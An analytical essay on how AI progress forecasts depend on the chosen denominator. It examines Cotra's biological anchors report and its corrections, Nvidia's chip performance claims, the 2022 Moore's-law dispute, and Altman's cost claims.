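Cotra expected the best ECI score to rise from 154 to 169 over the year, about as fast as it had recently been rising. The best models had passed 169 by November, but Epoch AI changed the index's statistical method that month, so part of the difference from the forecast may come from the new method rather than from progress.

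Cotra's forecasts for 2025, made a year earlier in December 2024, were too high on nearly every benchmark and much too low on the revenue of leading AI companies. Cotra expected annualized revenue to rise from $4.5 billion to $17 billion, and it reached $30.5 billion, although the starting figure may have been too low. Cotra used trends over time in both years, but the errors on AI capabilities were in opposite directions.

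According to AI Futures' *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for fully automated programming from late 2029 to mid-2028. He did so partly because of a switch to METR's new task set, so part of the revision came from a change in measurement.

### The steps of the biological anchors report

Cotra's most influential forecast, a 2020 draft report for the funder Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) on when AI might become transformative, combined several denominators. Cotra asked when a developer could afford to train a model that, run in many copies, would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did.

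Cotra first estimated how much computation the training would take with 2020 methods. She used six comparisons with biology, called "anchors", and gave each a weight. The table shows the medians and weights from Epoch AI's summary.

| Anchor | Median training compute (FLOP) | Weight |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Computation of one brain from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Brain-sized neural network, short horizon | 10³² | 15% |
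| Network with as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10³³ | 10% |
| Brain-sized neural network, medium horizon | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Brain-sized neural network, long horizon | 10³⁷ | 20% |
| All nervous systems over the course of evolution | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

The remaining 10% covers the possibility that every anchor is far too low. For the neural-network anchors, training compute is the product of three quantities:

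training compute = computation per second of experience × data points needed × horizon length

A second of experience is the time in which a model processes as much data as a person does in one second. The number of data points grows with the number of parameters. The horizon length is how much experience it takes to tell whether a small change to the model made it better or worse. METR's time horizon is a different measure. Cotra's short horizons run from one second to about 17 minutes, and the long ones from 12 days to 32 years. Cotra named the horizon length as the largest source of uncertainty.

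The second step was to project how much computation developers could afford. Cotra expected spending on the largest training run to rise quickly until 2025, then double every two years until it reached 1% of the GDP of the richest country. Cotra also expected the price of computation to halve every 2.5 years, and better algorithms to halve the computation required every two to three years. Together, these rates imply that effective compute would grow about 2.5× a year from 2025 onwards.

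Ajeya Cotra combined the two steps to estimate a probability of about 8% that transformative AI would be affordable before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100. Cotra chose 2050 as the median and, when announcing the draft, described the numbers as "very much in flux". Two years later, Cotra moved the median to 2040.

### The report card

In 2023 Tom Davidson, also at Open Philanthropy, extended the approach. According to Coefficient Giving's summary, Davidson calculated effective compute from the same terms as Cotra but added a feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research. In 2025 John Crox compared Davidson's inputs with Epoch AI's data on what had happened since. The blogger Scott Alexander applied the results to Cotra's report as well, in the February 2026 essay *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*

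| Yearly growth | Cotra and Davidson | Epoch AI's data |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Training compute | 2.8× | 3.6× |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 1.3× | 3.0× |
| Effective compute | 3.6× | 10.7× |

The 2.8× is calculated from the other two figures in its column. Effective compute grows a trillionfold in 22 years at the assumed rate and in 12 at the measured rate. On a logarithmic scale, algorithms account for about three-quarters of the gap between the two rates. The forecasts of spending and hardware prices were nearly right, and some of the remaining gap came from longer training runs, which Cotra and Davidson had left out.

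Alexander's 3.6× is probably a favourable reading of the forecast. Cotra's rates for the years after 2025 imply only 2.5×, so Alexander's figure seems to include the rapid rise in spending that Cotra expected before then. Crox's own comparison for Davidson's model was about 2.5× against 12×. Cotra's spending forecast therefore succeeded only for the first five years, and the slower growth forecast for later years has already proved too low.

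Cotra's figure for algorithms came mainly from Hernandez and Brown's measurement of image classifiers, which showed efficiency improving 1.7× a year. Cotra then lowered this rate, reasoning that researchers can improve performance on a narrow test with a clear score faster than they can improve general ability. This adjustment accounts for about 30% of the error on a logarithmic scale. The rest came from the measurement itself, which used AlexNet's accuracy as its target. That level was easy to reach by 2019, and efficiency improves faster at harder levels.

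Cotra's own doubts were an imperfect guide to which inputs would fail. Cotra admitted to "very little research into algorithmic progress trends", and that input did fail. But Cotra also called the hardware price forecasts "the most likely to be knowably mistaken", and those held up well.

Other forecasters did no better at predicting the inputs. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament with 80 superforecasters (people with excellent records in earlier contests) and 89 experts. Hadshar put the superforecasters' predictions into Cotra's model. The superforecasters expected more expensive hardware and lower spending than Cotra did, but faster algorithmic progress. With their inputs, the model gave a 35% chance of transformative AI by 2070 and 60% by 2100. Epoch AI's estimates for 2023 already contradicted some of their predictions, although these were made two years after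 Cotra's and for nearer dates.

### How much of the error was in the growth rate?

Alexander writes that Davidson's model gives 2030 for human-level AI once Epoch AI's growth rates replace its old ones. Crox calculates that the new growth rates account for only about half of the change in the forecast. On their own, they moved the date for full automation of the economy from 2040 to late 2034.

The other half came from lowering the compute required for full automation, which Davidson had assumed to be 10³⁶ FLOP with the algorithms of 2022. Crox guessed that the AI systems of late 2024 could already do about 2.5% of AI research tasks. In Davidson's model, going from 1% to 100% takes a millionfold increase in effective compute, so Crox put full automation at 2 × 10³² FLOP. This change alone moved the date to 2032, and both changes together moved it to late 2028. Crox settled on about 2030 after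 considering scenarios with slower growth.

Crox acknowledged that the 2.5% figure was hard to support with data, but it has held up reasonably well so far. Crox's central scenario had AI able to automate at least 20% of AI research by the end of 2026, and Anthropic reported in August that AI was doing 26% of the company's research and development work. The two percentages measure different things, however, because Crox weighted tasks by their economic value and Anthropic counted work done with only high-level supervision.

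In *Open Thread 422*, Alexander reports that the commenter David Schneider-Joseph also found a fault in the target, which relied on Cotra's estimate that AI methods were about 300 times less efficient than the brain, give or take a factor of ten. The evidence for that estimate included comparisons of dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. Most of it had nothing to do with the algorithms of 2020 and would have led to nearly the same estimate in 2000 or 2040. But if algorithms improve 3× a year, a 300-fold gap closes in about five years, so the same estimate could not be right at all those dates.

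*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* estimates that most efficiency gains appear only in large training runs. If so, a measurement at AlexNet's small scale would miss them, and a forecaster would have to predict algorithmic efficiency from computation instead of adding it as an independent yearly trend. This may explain Cotra's error, but that has not been established.

### Was the method sound?

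Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI, rejected Cotra's approach in 2021, regardless of its parameters. He saw no reason why the amount of computation the brain uses should indicate how much an artificial system needs, and he expected new methods to make the calculation irrelevant. He also expected AI much sooner than Cotra did. Alexander's 2022 essay *Biological Anchors* mentions an even-odds bet on 2030 that Yudkowsky offered, though not entirely seriously.

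A milder objection is that the estimates are too wide. According to *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines*, Cotra's distribution for the required computation spans more than 20 orders of magnitude, so it should hardly reduce anyone's uncertainty. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) calls such models fragile because modest changes to their parameters can move the forecast date by decades.

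Alexander replied that the extreme anchors cancel out, and that keeping only the most plausible one, a brain-sized network with a horizon of hours to days, barely changes the result. One critic rejected this defence, arguing that combining rough guesses works when each is off by a modest amount. If five factors are each wrong by a factor of two in random directions, the typical error in their product is less than fivefold. But the method fails if one factor has no connection to the question, and the critic thought the evolutionary anchor, which treats the average ancestor as a nematode worm, showed that Cotra's process could produce such factors.

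The choice of anchor matters less when growth is fast. The short-horizon and long-horizon medians differ by a factor of 100,000. Effective compute takes about 13 years to grow that much at Cotra's rate of 2.5× a year, but only about five at the measured rate of 10.7×. Cotra's low growth rate therefore also made the disputed biology look more important than the measured rate would have.

The two sides also disagree about whether a new method has already thrown off the calculation. The same critic points to reasoning models, which improved partly by using more computation per answer. Cotra's count of training compute leaves this out. Alexander considers these models a visible change, but a small one compared with the forecast's twelve orders of magnitude. Another commenter added that using more computation per answer soon becomes expensive. Ord's evidence suggests that longer reasoning explained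 most of the first reasoning models' gains on some tests. This supports the critic's point about the recent pace of progress, but it doesn't show that training compute was a poor guide over the whole decade.

Getting a date around 2030 from corrected inputs does not validate the method. No one has observed the event Cotra forecast, so Alexander compares the corrected date with what forecasters now expect. Many of them extrapolate the same trends in computation and algorithms, so some agreement is likely even if the method is wrong. The growth rates are the only part of the forecast we can score today.

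The spread of Cotra's distribution was too narrow because it included uncertainty about how much compute transformative AI would need, but little of the uncertainty about how fast prices and algorithms would improve. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, noted in an early critique that Cotra used single values instead of ranges for the halving times of compute prices and of the compute that algorithms require.

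### Comparing denominators with so few cases

These forecasts are famous partly because they failed or because the people involved were influential, so they can't show how often forecasts per dollar or per year go wrong. They also differ in target, growth rate and length. Moravec and Kurzweil both used dollars but got different results because they used different brain estimates and assumed different doubling times.

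Individual cases can show how an error arose, which is not visible in an average over thousands of hindcasts. Cotra's compound forecast was easier to correct after five years of new data because Crox could replace a yearly factor of 1.3 with 3.0 and recalculate. A forecaster who had extended a single line for clock speed had no separate term for heat to adjust. This advantage did not make Cotra's original date more accurate.

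A fair comparison would need forecasts of the same quantity for the same date, made from different denominators, and none of these cases includes such a pair. Even five pairs would be weak evidence, because if two denominators were equally good, one or the other would still give the more accurate forecast in all five by chance one time in sixteen.

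## How forecasters choose a denominator

To calculate a rate of AI progress, an analyst has to choose which systems to count, which years to cover, what to measure and what to divide by. The table shows the rate of progress since about 2023 for each denominator, with a headline that each rate would support.

| Denominator | What changed | Change per year | Possible headline |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
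| Years | Time horizon of the best agents | 6.9× longer | AI agents' time horizons double every four months |
| Years | Best ECI score | 14 points higher | AI keeps improving at a steady pace |
| Dollars, fixed level | Price of a given test score | 5–10× lower | AI gets up to ten times cheaper every year |
| Dollars, frontier | Cost of running the best-scoring model | 3–18× higher | The best AI costs more every year |
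| Researchers | Algorithmic progress per OpenAI employee | 57% lower | AI researchers achieve less and less |
| Computation, fixed level | Training compute for a given capability | About 10× lower | AI needs a tenth of last year's computation |
| Computation, frontier | Training compute of leading models | 5× higher | AI progress takes ever larger computers |
| Joules, per operation | Energy efficiency of leading chips | 1.4× higher | AI chips get 40% more efficient every year |
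| Joules, frontier | Energy to train a leading model | 2.8× higher | Training AI takes almost three times the energy each year |

All nine headlines could be true at once, although the rates don't cover exactly the same years. For both dollars and computation, the trend at a fixed performance level looks like good news and the trend at the frontier looks like bad news. Holding performance fixed therefore changes the conclusion more than switching between dollars and computation does.

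The figure for researchers is the weakest. It divides an assumed constant rate of algorithmic progress by OpenAI's staff, which grew about 2.3× a year, even though people outside OpenAI also contributed to the progress.

### Windows, scales, units and averages

A short time window can make growth look much faster. In *DL Efficiency Through Technology* (2024), slides for a workshop on the electricity use of data centres, Nvidia's chief scientist Bill Dally gave three growth rates for training compute: 3× a year before the transformer, 40× a year for transformers, and 3.8× a year overall. He cites only the 40× rate in his conclusion, but it can describe only a short period. Five years at that rate would multiply compute a hundred-million-fold, while his chart shows a ten-million-fold increase over twelve years.

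Percentages can mislead when a scale has no natural zero. According to Globaia, which uses Epoch AI's data, the best ECI score has risen from 122 in March 2023 to 174, a 43% increase. If Epoch AI had added 100 points to every score, the same progress would be a 23% increase.

The scale can also determine whether two tests agree on how far apart models are. Costa compared six models on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and on its harder successor, MMLU-Pro. A gap of one percentage point between two models on MMLU corresponded to a gap of about 1.3 points on MMLU-Pro. In log odds, the gaps were almost the same on both tests.

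Doubling or halving times can express the same rate as yearly multiples, but they are a poor way to express uncertainty. Gundlach and colleagues' central estimate is that the price of a given programming score falls 4.7× a year, which means it halves about every five months. Their 90% interval runs from 0.7× to 32×. At the upper end, the price halves every 2.4 months, but at the lower end there is no halving time because the price is rising. A forecaster who reports only "halves every five months" leaves out the possibility that the price is rising.

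Even the way an analyst averages can reverse a comparison. Suppose model A answers two questions correctly, one with 100 tokens and the other with 9,900, while model B answers each correctly with 1,000. Dividing all correct answers by all tokens gives 0.2 correct answers per thousand tokens for A and 1 for B. Averaging the per-question ratios instead gives about 5 for A and still 1 for B. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) recommends the first method, because the second gives too much weight to short, lucky successes and doesn't correspond to what a user pays overall.

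Peak speed is also easy to exaggerate, since a chip produces the most tokens when it serves so many users that each of them has to wait. Artificial Analysis' *First results from AA-AgentPerf* (2026) describes a test in which each simulated coding agent has to receive tokens at a set speed, such as 20 or 60 a second, and the testers add agents until the system can't keep up. The main result is the number of agents per megawatt, but Artificial Analysis also publishes results per chip and per system. The power figure leaves out cooling, networks and ordinary processors. For the first results, Nvidia tuned its own newest systems, while Artificial Analysis set up AMD's, so AMD's chips may have had more room for improvement.

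### Nvidia's thousandfold gain

In *Hardware for Deep Learning* (2023), Dally reported that the speed at which a single Nvidia chip runs AI models had increased a thousandfold in ten years. The K20X of 2012 performed 3.94 trillion operations a second and the H100 of 2022 performed 4,000 trillion. In 2024 Dally added the B200, at 20,000 trillion. The table shows how Dally divided up the gains.

| Source of the gain | K20X to H100 | K20X to B200 |
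| --- | --- | --- |
| Shorter number formats | 16× | 32× |
| Instructions that do more work at once | 12.5× | 12.5× |
| Manufacturing process | 2.5× | 3× |
| Skipping zeros | 2× | 2× |
| More silicon | – | 2× |
| Product | 1,000× | 4,800× |

The three chips' figures measure different operations. The K20X figure is for 32-bit numbers, the H100 figure for 8-bit numbers and the B200 figure for 4-bit numbers. An 8-bit format can represent at most 256 values and a 4-bit format only 16. Many trained models still work well with such short numbers, so the extra speed is useful, but it doesn't mean the chip does 32-bit calculations faster. The gain from skipping zeros requires a model in which half the parameters are zero, in a pattern the chip can use.

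The 12.5× gain from instructions is an improvement in chip design. Fetching and decoding an instruction takes about 30 picojoules, twenty times the energy of multiplying and adding a pair of 16-bit numbers. Newer chips have instructions that multiply whole blocks of numbers, which spreads this overhead across many calculations.

Holding the number format fixed gives a much lower rate of progress. In Epoch AI's data, the H100 is 17 times as fast as the K20X with 32-bit numbers, a gain of about 1.3× a year instead of 2×. The B200 is five times as fast as the H100 by Dally's count and 2.2 times as fast with 16-bit numbers, but slightly slower with 32-bit numbers. Since the B200 has about twice as much silicon, it is only about 10% faster per unit area with 16-bit numbers. Across the industry, Epoch AI attributes about half of the growth in performance since the introduction of shorter formats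 to those formats and the circuits built for them. It found that speed with 16-bit numbers grew 36% a year.

The thousandfold figure is therefore most relevant to companies that run already trained models using low-precision numbers. Developers who train models benefit later. Epoch AI's *Widespread adoption of new numeric formats took 3-4 years in past cycles* (2025) projects that 8-bit training will become standard around 2028, six years after the H100's release. The figure also does not account for price or power. By Dally's numbers, speed rose 5,000-fold between the K20X and the B200, while energy efficiency rose 1,250-fold, so the newer chip uses about four times as much power.

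People call this trend Huang's law, after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. A 2020 newspaper column quoted in The Chip Letter's *There's a new law going on* defined it as performance more than doubling every two years. At that rate, performance would grow more than 16-fold in eight years. Dally's chart shows a 317-fold gain over eight years.

### Was Moore's law dead in 2022?

In September 2022, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and Intel's chief executive, Pat Gelsinger, disagreed publicly within about a week of each other over whether Moore's law was dead. According to HotHardware's *NVIDIA CEO Declares Moore's Law Dead* (2022), Huang explained the prices of Nvidia's new graphics cards by saying that a newer manufacturing process had improved the chips by about 15% but raised their cost by more than that. He described Moore's law as a curve of transistor density against cost,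 and said the curve had turned down at around the 7-nanometre node.

Gelsinger said at an Intel event that Moore's law was "alive and well", as Intel's Schultz (2022) recorded. He was counting transistors per package. A chart in Gelsinger (2022), slides for a chip conference the month before, plots that number against years, with no axis for cost. A package can contain several pieces of silicon, so the count can rise even if transistors get no smaller or cheaper.

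Both men could find support in Moore's work. Huang's definition is close to the 1965 projection, which accounted for cost, while Gelsinger's is close to the 1975 projection, which did not. Gelsinger's slides also quote Moore's 1965 suggestion that building large systems from separately packaged parts might be cheaper.

However, Gelsinger's chart shows slower growth than he predicted. HotHardware's *Intel CEO Vows To Keep Moore's Law Going* quotes him as expecting to beat a doubling every two years. The chart rises from 100 billion transistors in 2022 to a trillion in 2030, a doubling every 2.4 years. Doubling every two years would give 1.6 trillion. In a later talk, covered in TechSpot's *Intel CEO Pat Gelsinger says Moore's Law isn't dead*, Gelsinger admitted that the law had slowed.

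Huang's definition leaves out what designers can do with the same transistors. According to Video Games Chronicle's *Declining GPU prices are a thing ‘of the past’, says Nvidia CEO*, Nvidia's RTX 4090 cost 7% more than its predecessor had two years earlier, but Nvidia claimed that it ran one game two to four times as fast. On those figures, performance per dollar rose by a factor of 1.9 to 3.7. (Some of the extra speed may have come from software that uses AI to generate frames instead of calculating them in the usual way.)

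According to TechPowerUp, AMD's technology chief, Mark Papermaster, took a position between the two. He expected Moore's law to last another six to eight years, but not at the old cost. His statement is the most informative of the three because it separates transistor density from price.

### Altman on resources, prices and value

Sam Altman's February 2025 essay *Three Observations* uses a different measure in each observation. The first is that a model's intelligence is roughly the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it. If so, each equal step in intelligence takes ten times the resources of the last, but Altman emphasises that the gains are continuous and predictable. The scaling laws he relies on predict a model's error, not its intelligence.

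The second observation is that the cost of using a given level of AI falls about tenfold every year, compared with a doubling every 18 months under Moore's law. Tenfold is near the top of the range that Gundlach and colleagues later measured. Processor prices are a closer comparison, and AI prices are still falling faster than Byrne and colleagues' price index for Intel's processors, which fell by a factor of 1.7 a year.

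Altman's example is weaker than the claim it supports. The price per token fell about 150-fold between GPT-4 in early 2023 and GPT-4o in mid-2024. Over 15 to 18 months, that is roughly 30- to 55-fold a year, far more than tenfold. The example compares the price per token of two different models, so it doesn't hold performance or the amount of work constant. The second observation also leaves out the rising cost of running the best model.

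If the first two observations held exactly, and training costs fell as fast as prices, a fixed budget would buy one more step of intelligence every year. Altman's argument for exponentially growing investment therefore depends on the third observation, that the economic value of each further step grows faster than exponentially. If each step costs ten times as much as the last, the investment pays off only if the value grows at least as fast, and the essay gives no measurement of that value.

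### Total cost and total energy

Sceptics often cite how much AI companies spend in total. In the comments on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander's blog, readers debated the arguments of Ed Zitron, a critic who focuses on the industry's finances. One reader found Zitron's financial analysis much stronger than his account of the technology, which seemed to assume that models had stopped improving. Another pointed out that Alexander and Zitron often don't contradict each other, because Alexander writes about capabilities and Zitron writes about whether the companies can pay for them.

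Total spending does not measure the rate of progress, because it leaves out what the money bought. If the price of an answer falls fivefold and customers buy twenty times as many, their total bill rises fourfold. But total spending does affect whether progress can continue. Alexander guessed that a collapse in investment would delay AI by only a year or two, because a rich company such as Google would buy its rivals' data centres cheaply and carry on. A reader replied that investment in chip factories would also collapse, so the supply of new computation would stop growing exponentially. Neither offered a calculation, but the reader's point matters for any forecast that relies on growing computation.

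Energy figures have the same ambiguity. Epoch AI found that the performance of leading AI supercomputers grew 2.5× a year, while their power needs and hardware costs doubled each year. On those trends, the largest would need 9 gigawatts in 2030. Someone worried about electricity can cite that total, while someone defending the industry can cite the 25% annual improvement in performance per watt.

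Dally's workshop slides use the more favourable measure. Dally writes in one heading that efficiency gains had offset the huge increase in demand, but in the conclusion writes that they had "partially offset" it. The slides show training compute growing ten-million-fold in twelve years and chip efficiency 1,250-fold. Even if training had benefited from the whole efficiency gain, the energy needed to train a leading model would have risen 8,000-fold.

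### Motives and innocent explanations

Digital Trends' *Intel says Moore's Law is alive and well. Nvidia says it's dead* argues that chip executives adopt whichever version of the law suits their business. Huang had higher prices to justify, and Gelsinger had new factories and a manufacturing plan to promote. Altman's company needs investors. One of Alexander's readers noted that Zitron also has a financial interest, since he charges for many of his articles.

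A forecaster's incentive to choose a figure doesn't show that the incentive determined the choice. For example, Dally published a breakdown of Nvidia's thousandfold gain and told engineers that number formats had contributed most, according to StatNano (2023). Altman began with a logarithmic relationship that critics of scaling also cite.

Forecasters also choose denominators for ordinary reasons. Developers have stopped publishing training compute for most leading models, but anyone can look up a release date or a price per token. After decades of Moore's law, people are used to plotting technology against years. Different questions need different denominators. Artificial Analysis, for example, chose megawatts because available power increasingly limits AI capacity.

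Changing measures when the old one becomes unfavourable is a better sign of motivated choice. In January 2025, Huang said that Nvidia's systems were improving "way faster than Moore's Law", as TechSpot reported, and cited a thirtyfold gain in running AI models. In 2022 he had used cost per transistor to explain why a graphics card was expensive. Each measure suited Nvidia at the time. However, the product had also changed, from a gaming card to a data-centre system, so the two statements don't settle whether he chose the measures for that reason.

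Long forecasts leave more room for adjustment because they combine many uncertain parameters. One of Alexander's readers suggested that social pressure might have largely decided the result of Cotra's biological anchors forecast in advance. The reader argued that if Cotra had used a better estimate of algorithmic progress, she might have changed other parameters to keep the date sounding reasonable. The reader attributed this to ordinary motivated reasoning, not deception.

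This is conjecture, and the evidence for it is indirect. Cotra later moved the forecast in the same direction as general opinion, and attributed the change more to further thought and discussion than to events. But the revision came before ChatGPT, which changed general opinion the most. Alexander had considered the idea but came to doubt it, because Cotra had only one study of algorithmic progress to work from, and even rounding its result up would have given a date far too late.

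The reader replied that Cotra's revision included about five changes that brought the date forward, none of which simply raised the rate of algorithmic progress. The model could therefore have produced an earlier date from the start. This shows that Cotra had room to adjust the forecast, but it doesn't show that Cotra used it. Checking that would require a dated record of each parameter and of the forecast it produced at the time.

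### How much the choice of measure matters

*The Efficiency Misnomer* (2021) compared neural networks on several common measures of efficiency, including parameters, FLOP and speed, and showed how easily a change of measure can alter their ranking. A network that reuses the same parameters in several layers has fewer parameters but does no less computation. A network that uses only some of its parameters for each input has many parameters but does little computation. Two networks with equal FLOP can also run at different speeds if one has to do more of its steps in sequence. The paper concludes that reporting only some of these measures misrepresents efficiency more often than people think.

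*Assessing technical and cost efficiency of research activities* (2018) ranked Italian universities by publications per scientist, by publications per unit of cost, and by a method that compares each university with the most efficient ones. The overall results were strongly correlated, but individual ranks could change a lot. One university's biologists came 17th by the efficiency method, 27th per scientist and 29th per unit of cost. Its earth scientists came 16th by the efficiency method but 8th per scientist.

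Neither study tests whether people choose a measure because they like its result. A direct test would record which measures forecasters planned to use and compare them with the ones they published.

A calculation shows why such a record would be useful. Suppose two AI models are equally good, and an analyst can choose among five independent measures, each equally likely to favour either model. The chance that at least one favours the analyst's preferred model is 97%. If the analyst must name three in advance and report them all, the chance that all three favour that model is 12.5%. Real measures are correlated, so the difference between the two chances would be smaller in practice.

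### Checks for readers

A few checks can catch most of these problems:

- Look for a denominator that the forecaster named before seeing the data, and see whether later forecasts use the same one.
- Work out the result under two other denominators. If the verdict changes, report all three.
- Find out whether the figure describes the best system or a fixed level of performance, and which level.
- Move the start date by a year and leave out the newest system.
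- Check that a token, an operation or a task means the same thing at both dates.
- Convert doubling times into yearly multiples, including both ends of the uncertainty range.
- Compare the test score with results on real work. In November 2026, Epoch AI gave six models tasks from its own staff's work, and none met its standard for employees, including the two with the highest ECI scores.

The claim that AI gets ten times cheaper every year is about the dollar price of a fixed level of performance. The rate depends on which level is chosen, because the price of high scores has fallen much faster than the price of low ones. If the evidence is a price per token, the reader also needs to know how many tokens the newer model uses for the same task. A more careful version of the claim is that customers usually pay much less for last year's level of performance, but those who always want the best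 model pay more.
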